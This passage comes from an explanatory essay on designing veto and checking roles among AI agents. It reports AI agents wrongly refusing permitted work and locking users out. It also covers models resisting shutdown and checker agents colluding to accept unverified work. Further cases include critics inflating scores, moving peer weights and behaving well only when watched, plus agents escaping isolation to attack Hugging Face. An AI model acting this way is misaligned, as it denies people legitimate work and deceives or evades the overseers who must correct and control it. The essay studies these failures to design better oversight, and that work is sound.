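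The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay would do and how long a proper review takes. In the experiment by Yan, people took about eight seconds to judge each action, so a 40-second window would leave time for about five simple decisions, but not for investigating thousands of accounts. If the supervisor answers 70% of requests within an hour and 95% within a day, waiting a day instead of an hour cuts the share of sound deletions that the system blocks from about 31% to 7%, and costs only $20 in extra storage. But a day's wait would be useless for an order to move old logs off a disk that will be full in ten minutes.

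### Authority granted in advance

Some decisions can't wait for an answer, and refusing by default would do as much harm as acting. Governments faced this problem with nuclear weapons because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and an attack could kill the president or cut communications before he could give an order. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain US commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. This made it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but it also meant more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

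Pre-delegation differs from treating silence as consent. The person with authority decides in advance, while there is still time to think, which actions are acceptable and under what conditions. Before acting, an agent needs evidence that those conditions hold, and an unanswered message isn't enough.

For the full disk, the supervisor could let an agent move logs older than ninety days to a named archive when less than 5% of the space is free. The permission might cover at most 50 gigabytes a day, expire after a month and require a report after each use. A gate can check all these limits without contacting anyone. If the agent needs to free more space than the daily limit allows, it has to wake somebody up. The permission should not cover deleting customer accounts, however full the disk is.

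## Keeping a veto from becoming obstruction

Treating silence as refusal protects against irreversible mistakes, but it also lets a veto holder stop sound work for as long as nobody answers. A holder might do this because it misjudges the order, wants something in return for letting it through, is faulty, or has been manipulated.

### Telling the causes apart

An executor might keep refusing to delete dormant accounts because some hold unspent credit. If it is simply mistaken, proof that the company has refunded the credit should end the refusal. An agent that uses its veto to bargain gives way when it gets a concession, even though the order hasn't changed. For example, an agent working for the marketing department might approve the deletion once marketing gets the freed storage. If someone planted a note in a customer record to make the executor refuse, the refusal should end when the company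 removes the note.

| Cause | Typical signs in the record | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken caution | The holder blocks similar sound orders for the same reason | Supply the missing fact and resubmit the order |
| Bargaining | The reasons keep changing, or the veto ends after an unrelated concession | Ask a holder with nothing to gain |
| Fault or manipulation | Vetoes begin suddenly after an update or a new document | Repeat the check with the old version or without the document |

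None of these signs is proof. An honest holder can find a second problem after the planner has fixed the first, for instance.

A high share of false vetoes does not prove obstruction either. The holder in the earlier example blocked 80 harmful orders and about 2,000 sound ones, so 96% of its vetoes were false, yet it saved nearly $40 million. A sudden change in the pattern of vetoes is more informative than the share that are false.

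Today's agents have few interests of their own to bargain for, but they may represent people who have such interests. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could block a company-wide strategy by declaring a "non-concur". The dispute then went up the hierarchy, often for months. Louis Gerstner abolished the practice after he became chief executive.

A holder that bargains with its veto can extract at most roughly the cost of the delay it can cause. If it can hold up the deletion for a day, the delay costs about $20 in storage. If it can permanently block a project worth $10,000, it can demand most of that amount. A short veto followed by an independent decision therefore removes most of the reason to bargain.

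### How often AI agents refuse sound work

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, such as finance and software operations. Each agent had tools and a policy stating what it could do. In some runs a simulated user tried to talk the agent into a forbidden action, and in others the user wanted something the policy allowed. The conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The table gives the results for six of the models.

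| Model | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Of the 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused work least often and Mistral Large 3 most often. Except for Claude Opus 4.6, the models that wrongly refused the most work also tended to carry out the most forbidden actions. Most wrongful refusals therefore seem to come from misjudging what the policy allowed, rather than from deliberately accepting more false vetoes to catch more forbidden orders.

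Opus 4.6 is closer to the cautious pattern. It completed only 74% of permitted tasks that closely resembled the attacks, while Llama 3.3 completed 98%. Because of that resemblance, the figures probably overstate how often agents refuse ordinary work. Llama's rates of completion and wrongful refusal on these tasks add up to 107%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

Earlier refusals can make an agent more likely to refuse again. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put examples of earlier refusals into an agent's context and then gave it an ordinary task. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused none of the tasks with no examples, but 14.8% with 20. Qwen3-30B rose only from 0% to 0.8%, while the smallest Gemma 4 model tested refused 15.7% even without examples. A single example never added more than 2.4 percentage points to the wrongful refusal rate.

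An executor that has rightly refused several deletions may then refuse harmless work too. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the next job to a new executor and keeping the record of disputed orders at the permission gate, outside the executor's context.

Agents can also be wrong about who owns a file. In preliminary tests for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code that needed a malware audit. It refused to edit them and made no progress. The researchers then told every agent that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal reminders suggesting otherwise. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a company an attacker could give an agent the same instructions. Agents should be able to check a file's owner in a record that outsiders can't change.

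### When veto holders want different things

Veto holders can block each other's work even if all are honest and well informed. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players or their aims are further apart. It also becomes harder when the members within each group agree more closely, because a divided group can form a majority for a wider range of proposals.

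In the simplest case, the players must decide a single number. If the current value is q and a veto player prefers x, the player accepts any value between q and 2x − q, because these values are at least as close to x as q is. A change is possible only if all the players' ranges overlap somewhere other than at q.

Suppose a company deletes accounts after 24 months without a login, and its agents want to change the rule:

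- An agent responsible for costs prefers 6 months, so it accepts any period shorter than 24.
- An agent responsible for customer service prefers 18 months, so it accepts 12 to 24.
- An agent responsible for legal risk prefers 30 months, so it accepts 24 to 36.

If only the costs and service agents have a veto, they can agree on any period from 12 to 24 months. If the legal agent also has one, all three accept only the current 24 months, so nothing changes. If the third agent instead preferred 12 months, its veto would make no difference, because it would accept every period that the first two both accept. The distance between the veto holders' aims can therefore matter more than the number of holders.

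Tsebelis's *Veto Players* uses these ideas to compare governments with very different formal structures, such as those of the United States and Denmark. The theory doesn't always predict reform well, because economic crises and swings between governments with different aims can bring about change even when veto players have very different preferences.

An AI agent's veto should cover only a particular kind of harm, not whatever the agent dislikes. The legal agent could block a deletion that would break a law on keeping records. It could only advise against a 12-month retention rule that was lawful but shorter than it preferred.

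### The liberum veto

The best-known example of obstruction by veto is the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session by objecting. From the mid-17th century, an objection to one law also cancelled every other law the session had passed. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures, about one in five of all sessions, to the liberum veto.

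People often date the first such failure to 1652, when a deputy named Siciński objected to extending a session beyond its time limit and then left. According to the Polish journal Teologia Polityczna, nobody noticed the objection until another deputy pointed it out. The presiding officer paused the session and had people search for Siciński, hoping to persuade him to withdraw it. After almost two days without finding him, the officer closed the session, and it passed no laws. In software, an executor that crashes after refusing an order can't be questioned either, so its evidence should still be available to whoever has to decide.

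Foreign governments later bought vetoes. The historian Urszula Kosińska describes in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* how Russia set aside about 20,000 rubles for bribes in years when the Sejm met, and also gave away furs, jewels and other valuables. Its paid agents dragged out debates or hired deputies to break up the session. Prussia supplied money and helped hide Russia's role.

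Bribery didn't always work. Russia's first known attempt to break up a session of the Polish parliament, in 1718, failed because the king and the nobles were united, and attempts in 1724 and 1726 failed too. But under Augustus III, who reigned from the 1730s until 1763, only the 1736 session passed any laws.

The rule made bribery cheap because a buyer needed only one deputy. If each of 100 deputies independently has a 2% chance of being open to a bribe, there is an 87% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.98^100). The same problem affects a hierarchy in which any of 100 agents can block an order. The previous section argued for letting any one holder veto a high-stakes order, but it assumed that holders make honest mistakes. If an attacker can manipulate some of them, each extra holder also gives the attacker another possible way to stop the work.

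The deputies' stated reasons were often poor evidence of their real ones. The 1746 session broke up over whether to bring in candles, and the 1748 session over taxes and a customs duty. Kosińska regards these as pretexts. In 1754 the faction that had campaigned for reform wrecked the session after losing the king's favour. A session could also get around the veto by declaring itself a confederation and deciding by majority, which is how reformers abolished the liberum veto in 1791.

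Historians disagree about how much of the Commonwealth's decline the veto explains. Lewandowska-Malec (2025) traces much of the veto's bad reputation to a 1918 book by Władysław Konopczyński, who condemned it as a constitutional anomaly. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits the veto with restraining kings and helping to protect religious tolerance. Kosińska points out that historians' views of the veto tend to depend on the period they study. Parliament could still overcome its weaknesses in a crisis in the earlier period, but specialists in the 18th century see the veto as the main tool for destroying parliament.

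Economic evidence also suggests that the failed sessions did damage. Malinowski (2019), in *Economic Consequences of State Failure*, found that Polish markets were more closely integrated when parliament was active, and more fragmented when vetoes kept it from making laws. The veto helped to keep the country weak, but these findings don't prove that it destroyed the state. Russia also imposed a king by force in the 1730s, and later used military pressure to make Poland restore the veto after reformers had weakened it.

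Russia stopped respecting the veto when it became inconvenient. In 1773 a deputy, Tadeusz Reytan, tried to stop the session that was to approve the first partition of Poland. Kosińska considers this perhaps the only veto that matched the ideal of one honest deputy standing up to a corrupt or frightened majority. Russia demanded that parliament ignore the protest and threatened to abolish the state if it didn't.

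### Refusing without causing harm

Even a justified refusal can become obstruction if the agent does more than refuse. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 2026) calls this a "destructive refusal". Its main example is a post about a swarm of agents that locked the cofounder of the post's writer out of their startup's AI system for more than 24 hours. The essay doesn't explain what triggered the lockout, so the case is better evidence that such refusals can happen than of how or why they do.

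Another example is an agent that writes notes into shared memory to prevent other agents from completing a task. The term also covers safeguards that respond to an attack by switching to a weaker model, which may be easier for the attacker to manipulate. hadad argues that an agent should stop and tell the user that it can't continue. Its provider may then ban the account or, in severe cases, contact the authorities, but the agent shouldn't make those decisions.

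Security is a strong reason for this rule. If an agent locks out anyone who appears to be doing something terrible, an attacker can shut down an organisation by planting a file or sending an email that makes an innocent user look guilty. If this happened during maintenance of a hospital's medical records, doctors could lose access in the middle of treatment. They might be unable to persuade the agent to restore it, because developers train models to resist excuses and pressure.

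False alarms would cause many lockouts even without an attacker triggering them. Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious, and an agent recognises 90 of them but also wrongly suspects one in every 1,000 innocent users. It would lock out about 1,000 innocent people to stop 90 malicious ones. An ordinary refusal would briefly delay most of those innocent people instead of locking them out for a day.

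hadad adds that serious criminals can isolate an agent so that it has nothing to lock. This argument is weaker for an employee who uses the company's own system to destroy evidence, since the employee may not control that system. But the company can prepare for such cases by having the gate alert its security team, which can then decide whether to suspend the employee's access.

The memory notes differ from the gate proposed earlier, which would block every executor from carrying out a disputed deletion. The company sets the gate's rule in advance, the supervisor can see the hold, and an authorised person can lift it. An executor that leaves hidden instructions for other agents makes up its own rule, and perhaps nobody will know to remove it.

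Resisting a stop, which Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid, is a more serious form of obstruction. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and the models may have been pursuing the task rather than trying to survive. Either way, a company shouldn't rely on an agent's cooperation to stop it. The stop control should cut off the agent's tools and processes from outside, and the agent should have no permission to change that control.

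### When stopping halfway is dangerous

An agent that stops immediately can leave the work in a worse state than if it had never started. Deleting a customer's account might involve removing the login, the contact details and the credit balance. If the executor stops after the first two steps, the company still owes the customer money but no longer knows whom to pay.

Databases can prevent partly finished changes by grouping several steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An executor that objects partway through an account can cancel the transaction, which returns the account to its earlier state, and then stop before the next account.

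The executor needs advance permission to clean up this way, and that permission should be narrow. It may cancel its own unfinished changes and release any records it has locked. It shouldn't restore accounts that another agent deleted, even if it thinks the deletion was wrong, because restoring old data can erase newer work.

Some jobs are harder to undo. Suppose an agent moving customer records to a new server discovers that some contain errors. Finishing would take ten minutes and create 50 more faulty records, which staff could correct for $10 each. Stopping would take the website offline for two hours, at $5,000 an hour. The agent should finish the move and then pause, because correcting the extra records would cost $500, while the outage would cost $10,000.

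An agent often won't know these costs in the middle of a job, so the person who designs the job should mark the points where stopping is safe and say what the agent should do between them. If a job has no safe stopping point after it begins, the veto holder has to check it before the first step.

### A short veto that brings help

Toyota's assembly lines limit the disruption caused by a call to stop. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light and plays a tune to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. If the leader can solve the problem before then, they cancel the stop. Otherwise, that part of the line stops until the leader has dealt with the problem.

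If a car spends 60 seconds in the station and the worker pulls the cord after 40, the leader has 20 seconds to respond before anything stops. A mistaken pull therefore does little harm. The worker also can't use the cord to redesign the car or hold up the factory for a better job, because the problem passes quickly to someone else.

An AI executor's veto can work similarly. If the next few steps are easy to undo, the agent can continue to the next safe stopping point while it calls for help. If the next step is irreversible, the gate has to hold it immediately. In both cases, unrelated work should continue, so an objection to deleting accounts shouldn't stop another executor from compressing old logs.

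### Who should decide an appeal

The planner shouldn't decide whether to override a veto on its own order. It has already judged the order sound, often from the same incomplete information that caused any mistake in it. If a planner overturned nine out of ten vetoes regardless of their merits, a gate that caught 80% of harmful orders would stop only 8% of them. The planner can still correct its order or explain why it thinks the objection is wrong.

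The veto holder shouldn't decide the appeal either, because it would be judging its own objection. The appeal should go to the human supervisor or a deputy with authority over the same records. If the supervisor personally gave the order and the veto holder objects that the order breaks a law, someone from the legal department should also have to agree.

Whoever decides should see the supervisor's original request, the exact order, the evidence for the objection and the planner's reply. They also need to know what the agents have already done and whether it can be undone. A message that says only "deletion blocked, approve?" encourages people to approve without checking.

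Appeals can reverse false vetoes, but they can also let harmful orders through. Suppose a reviewer overturns 80% of false vetoes and 10% of justified ones. If every veto is appealed, the share of sound orders that stay blocked falls from 2% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful orders stopped also falls, from 80% to 72%.

Whether appeals are worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier example with 100 harmful orders among 100,000, the reviewer would save about $320,000 by releasing 1,600 sound orders, but releasing eight more harmful orders at $500,000 each would cost $4 million. Appeals would save money only if the reviewer overturned less than about 0.8% of justified vetoes. If the 100,000 orders were routine and included just one $10,000 mistake, the same reviewer would save $320,000 and add only about $800 in expected harm, before counting the cost of the reviewer's time. Routine orders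 should therefore have a quick override process, with a more demanding one for irreversible orders.

A deputy can make appeals faster without making them less careful. If the supervisor answers 70% of appeals within an hour, and the rest then go to a deputy who answers at the same rate, 91% will have an answer within two hours. This assumes the two aren't usually busy at the same time.

As in Codex, an override should cover only the exact order that the person reviewed. The veto holder shouldn't then be able to block that order again for the same reason, since that would let it ignore the person's decision. It should be able to object again if it finds new evidence.

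### The procedure for the dormant accounts

Suppose the gate failed to check credit balances, and an executor has already deleted 500 of the 40,000 accounts when it finds that 3,000 of the remaining ones hold unspent credit. A refusal could then proceed as follows:

1. The executor cancels any half-finished deletion and stops before the next account.
2. It reports that it has deleted 500 accounts and left 39,500 in place. It lists the 3,000 accounts with credit and says where it found the balances.
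3. The gate holds the rest of the deletion for every executor. Other work continues.
4. The executor takes no further action over the dispute. It doesn't lock anyone out, contact customers or tell other agents to refuse.
5. The planner can submit a new list without the 3,000 accounts, which the gate checks as a new order. It can't lift the hold on the original list.
6. If the planner still wants to delete all the accounts, the supervisor receives the full record and has an hour to answer. After that, the request also goes to a deputy. The hold remains if neither answers.
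7. The supervisor or deputy can cancel the order, change it or approve the exact list for one attempt. The gate records who decided and why.
8. Someone checks whether the 500 deleted accounts also held credit, and restores any that did from a backup.

If it turns out the company had already refunded the credit, it should give the executor access to the refund records, or the next deletion will probably stop for the same reason.

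## Keeping veto holders from colluding

A veto holder colludes when it sides with the agent it should be checking and lets through orders it ought to block. Collusion is harder to notice than obstruction, where the veto holder blocks too much, because the work continues and nobody complains.

### Making honesty worth more than the bribe

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem with a three-level model. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor observes things about the agent that the principal can't. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which it can't forge but can hide by claiming to have found nothing. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it. In a hierarchy of AI agents, the veto holder corresponds to Tirole's supervisor, and the human overseeing the hierarchy corresponds to the principal.

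Suppose a builder can save $10,000 by using weaker steel, which would later cost the owner $50,000 in repairs. If an inspector finds out, the builder would pay up to $10,000 to keep the inspector quiet, so the owner has to offer the inspector more than $10,000 for reporting it. The owner still ends up almost $40,000 better off than if the inspector had stayed quiet.

A smaller reward is enough if bribery is difficult or risky. Honest reporting pays when the reward R satisfies:

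R > k·B − q·F

B is the most the agent would pay, k is the share of the bribe that the inspector can use after hiding it, q is the chance that a bribed inspector is caught, and F is the fine. If B is $10,000 and hiding the money uses up 30% of it, the bribe is worth at most $7,000 to the inspector. If audits also catch a quarter of bribed inspectors and fine them $20,000 each, the expected fine is $5,000, and a reward of just over $2,000 is enough.

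The owner can also reduce B. If the owner buys the steel, the builder saves nothing by using a weaker kind and has no reason to offer a bribe.

Rewards are riskier when the inspector can fake a test result, because the owner would also pay for false reports and the inspector could threaten to file one against an honest builder. Rewarding an AI enforcer for every veto would similarly encourage false vetoes, so any reward should depend on evidence that someone else can check.

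### When feedback rewards approval

AI agents have little use for money, but the feedback they receive can have the same effect as a bribe. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game designed by Shi and colleagues in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. They play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. The rule allows an agent to accept its peer's work only after reading the complete log of how the peer did it. But the logs are much too long to fit in the messages the agents can send, so the rule always requires them to reject the work.

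After each verdict, the agents learn whether the work was correct, and a verdict that matches earns 10 points. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Peers were right 87% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. That 7.4-point difference gave agents an incentive to accept even though nobody offered them a bribe.

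Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and no pair of agents colluded in the first episode. But in 93.6% of runs, agents later began accepting each other's work without the log. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

A penalty for accepting bad work has to grow with the peer's ability. Suppose accepting earns 1 point if the work is right and loses 1 + λ points if it is wrong, while rejecting loses 1 point if the work is right and earns 1 if it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence pays better unless the extra penalty λ is at least:

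(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

A checker gains more by not checking as its executor becomes more reliable, so λ has to rise from about 11 at 87% accuracy to 36 at 95%.

Agents can collude in this way without a secret deal. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used the same game and found that only 9 of 45 colluding pairs had begun with an explicit agreement. In the other 36, an agent had relaxed the rule by itself. Cahyono considers this a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could follow, and is more concerned that the habit continues after the reward is gone.

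### Agents with the same training

Agents that run on the same model can also coordinate with little communication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents sold products they had all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

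These agents were competitors rather than checkers, but an enforcer could start coordinating with a planner in a similar way. Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. This similarity also leads copies to make the same errors without coordinating.

Agents with the same training don't always cooperate. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran this four-hour test 120 times per model. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

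In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to find the fastest version, which no user had agreed to, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. Agents can therefore make peace in ways that go against the interests of the people they work for.

A veto holder may also go along with a group because the others seem to agree. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If only the executor knows about the unspent credit, it could easily give way in such a discussion, which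 is a reason to let it stop the deletion without winning a vote.

### The July 2026 message board

The largest known case of AI agents governing each other began with a shared goal. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

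Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they wanted a passing score anyway. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as caring about how the exercises were scored and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but the gap suggests that a common goal mattered more than loyalty.

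A hierarchy soon formed on the board. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also invented rules for shared items. An item could have an owner, a HOLD meant others should leave it alone, and a VETO meant an agent should not go ahead with a proposal.

Some agents took these rules seriously. One team allowed only the owner of a shared file to write to it. When the file disappeared and the owner stopped responding, a teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent obeyed a HOLD even though it believed many others were violating it.

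Other agents followed the rules in name only. One announced a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another had obtained credentials for an outside service and took the absence of a HOLD as permission to find out what they gave access to. Both agents treated silence as consent, though nobody had had a real chance to object.

The agents also had trouble telling who had issued an order, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any authority. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

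None of these rules stopped the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines but otherwise continued.

The vetoes and holds mostly protected the group's project from its own members, for example by keeping agents from overwriting each other's work. Nobody on the board represented OpenAI or Hugging Face. One veto did protect an outsider. An agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to some data, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. But the vetoing agent seems to have been a leading participant in the attack. Agents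 can therefore respect each other's vetoes, and even apply some ethical limits, while their project does serious harm.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They kept to seven questions agreed with the company. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, and the investigators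 worry that it described the agents too favourably.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

### Models that protect other models from shutdown

An agent may also protect another agent without gaining anything. Potter and colleagues (2026) had a "critic" agent grade another agent's work, where a low score would lead to the other agent's shutdown. In other scenarios, the critic managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The critic also came across a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

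The researchers counted how often the critic inflated the score, disabled the shutdown, moved the weights to safety or behaved properly only when it thought humans were watching. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the research, says the prompts never mentioned protecting the other agent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the original models and 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust score. In most scenarios, critics again protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. An AI model scored many of the runs, which adds some uncertainty.

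The replication also followed a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, through its later training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after the first stage tested and 15.1% after the last. The rate of moving the weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for moved weights would have wrongly concluded that training had mostly solved the problem.

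The researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among machines. It is still dangerous in an enforcer, because a supervisor who receives an inflated score doesn't know anything is wrong. Some Claude models instead openly refused to grade, which at least lets the supervisor give the job to someone else.

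### Replacing the checker

A company that catches two agents colluding might replace one of them, preferably with a different model. Cahyono tested this and several other remedies on 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had twice accepted each other's unverified work, then resumed it with one change. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

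| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one, and the reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A new agent replaces one, and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
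| Both agents lose their memory, and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended the collusion only when the reward also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The collusion ended only because the new agent always rejected such work.

When the reward continued, using a different model for the newcomer didn't reliably prevent collusion, which formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did best, colluding again in 13 of 30 runs. A second model also means another supplier to pay and test, and it may be worse at spotting harmful orders. The peer-protection results are another reason to doubt this approach, since a critic that shields a human colleague would probably also shield a peer from another developer.

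### Restricting communication and memory

Cutting off communication makes explicit deals harder, but the pricing agents colluded without a private channel, and the agents on the message board got around their isolation. Restrictions can even cause collusion. In the game Luo and Cahyono used, the message limit kept the evidence from reaching the checker.

Restricting persuasion is better than restricting evidence. The gate for the dormant accounts already does this, because the executor can send it only a list. The company could also hide from the gate which agent prepared the list, how well that agent has worked with the gate before, and what will happen to that agent if the gate refuses. None of these studies tested this, but the effect of the trust scores suggests that it would help. Hiding these details takes little effort, though investigators need a separate record of who did what.

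Erasing both agents' memory ended collusion in every pair. When Cahyono erased only the past chat, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part. A permission gate loses very little in a full reset, because each of its decisions should depend on current evidence. An executor loses much more if it has spent days learning how a company's systems work.

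### Reporting to people outside the chain

A separate reporting line lets an executor or enforcer alert a person without going through the planner. The message-board incident shows why agents need one, but it doesn't show that they would use it, because the agents that saw no way to alert a human didn't look for one. So a developer should give each agent a reporting tool, tell the agent when to use it, and keep the planner from reading or blocking the reports.

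Warning agents that they are being watched is a weak safeguard against collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly when agents priced market goods or made similar decisions. One agent colluded significantly more after learning that its thoughts would be monitored.

A monitor can also look for collusion in a model's internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested such a monitor on agents that received identical prompts and each decided whether to collude, so the monitor couldn't just detect an instruction to collude. The monitor caught 45% of attempts when set to raise false alarms in 1% of honest cases. If 100 of 10,000 cases involved collusion, it would catch 45 and raise 99 false alarms. It also needs access to the model's internals, which many companies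 that rent a model don't have.

Every report or alarm takes up someone's time, and people check less carefully as they get used to the work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. The study recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. However, rotation brings in reviewers who know less about the system.

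### Rewarding reports and evidence

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel. They suggest that AI systems could likewise grant immunity to the first agent that reports collusion and less leniency to later ones. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a version in which an informer anonymously submits evidence and a deposit, and receives a reward once the system confirms the collusion. The deposit should discourage false reports.

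Such schemes may work less well on AI agents than on companies. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly modify an agent with almost no effort, so a punished agent can return under a new name. Agents also don't always respond to a change in the payoffs. In Cahyono's experiment, the penalty for accepting unverified work was 10 points, as much as a correct verdict could earn, so accepting could never score higher than rejecting. Yet two of the models hardly changed their behaviour. Tirole's supervisor would have started reporting at once, but these agents relied on their record of what had worked before.

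Rewards during training had a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on the same game, but based the reward on whether the agent had the evidence:

- With the complete log, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.
- Without the log, accepting lost 1 point and rejecting earned nothing.

The share of episodes with collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in the agents' own work. When the log could get through, the agents accepted work as often as before, so they hadn't simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent also kept rejecting unverified work when its partner was untrained and accepted everything. A company can use the method only if it can retrain the model and has software that detects whether the evidence arrived. The researchers tested it on only one model and one game, so a company would need to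 repeat the test on its own tasks.

### Fixing the rule that agents evade

The most dependable remedy in Cahyono's tests was to make the rule possible to follow, which worked without anyone having to detect the collusion first. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

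A similar problem could arise with the dormant accounts. Suppose the gate requires proof of a backup, but the executor has no access to the backup system. Sound deletions can then go ahead only if the gate waives the requirement, and an AI gate that remembers past cases may come to waive it for every deletion. The company should give the gate direct access to the backup records. This is easy once someone has identified the problem, but the reason for evading a rule may be much harder to find in a real system than in a game built around it.

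## Testing whether the veto works

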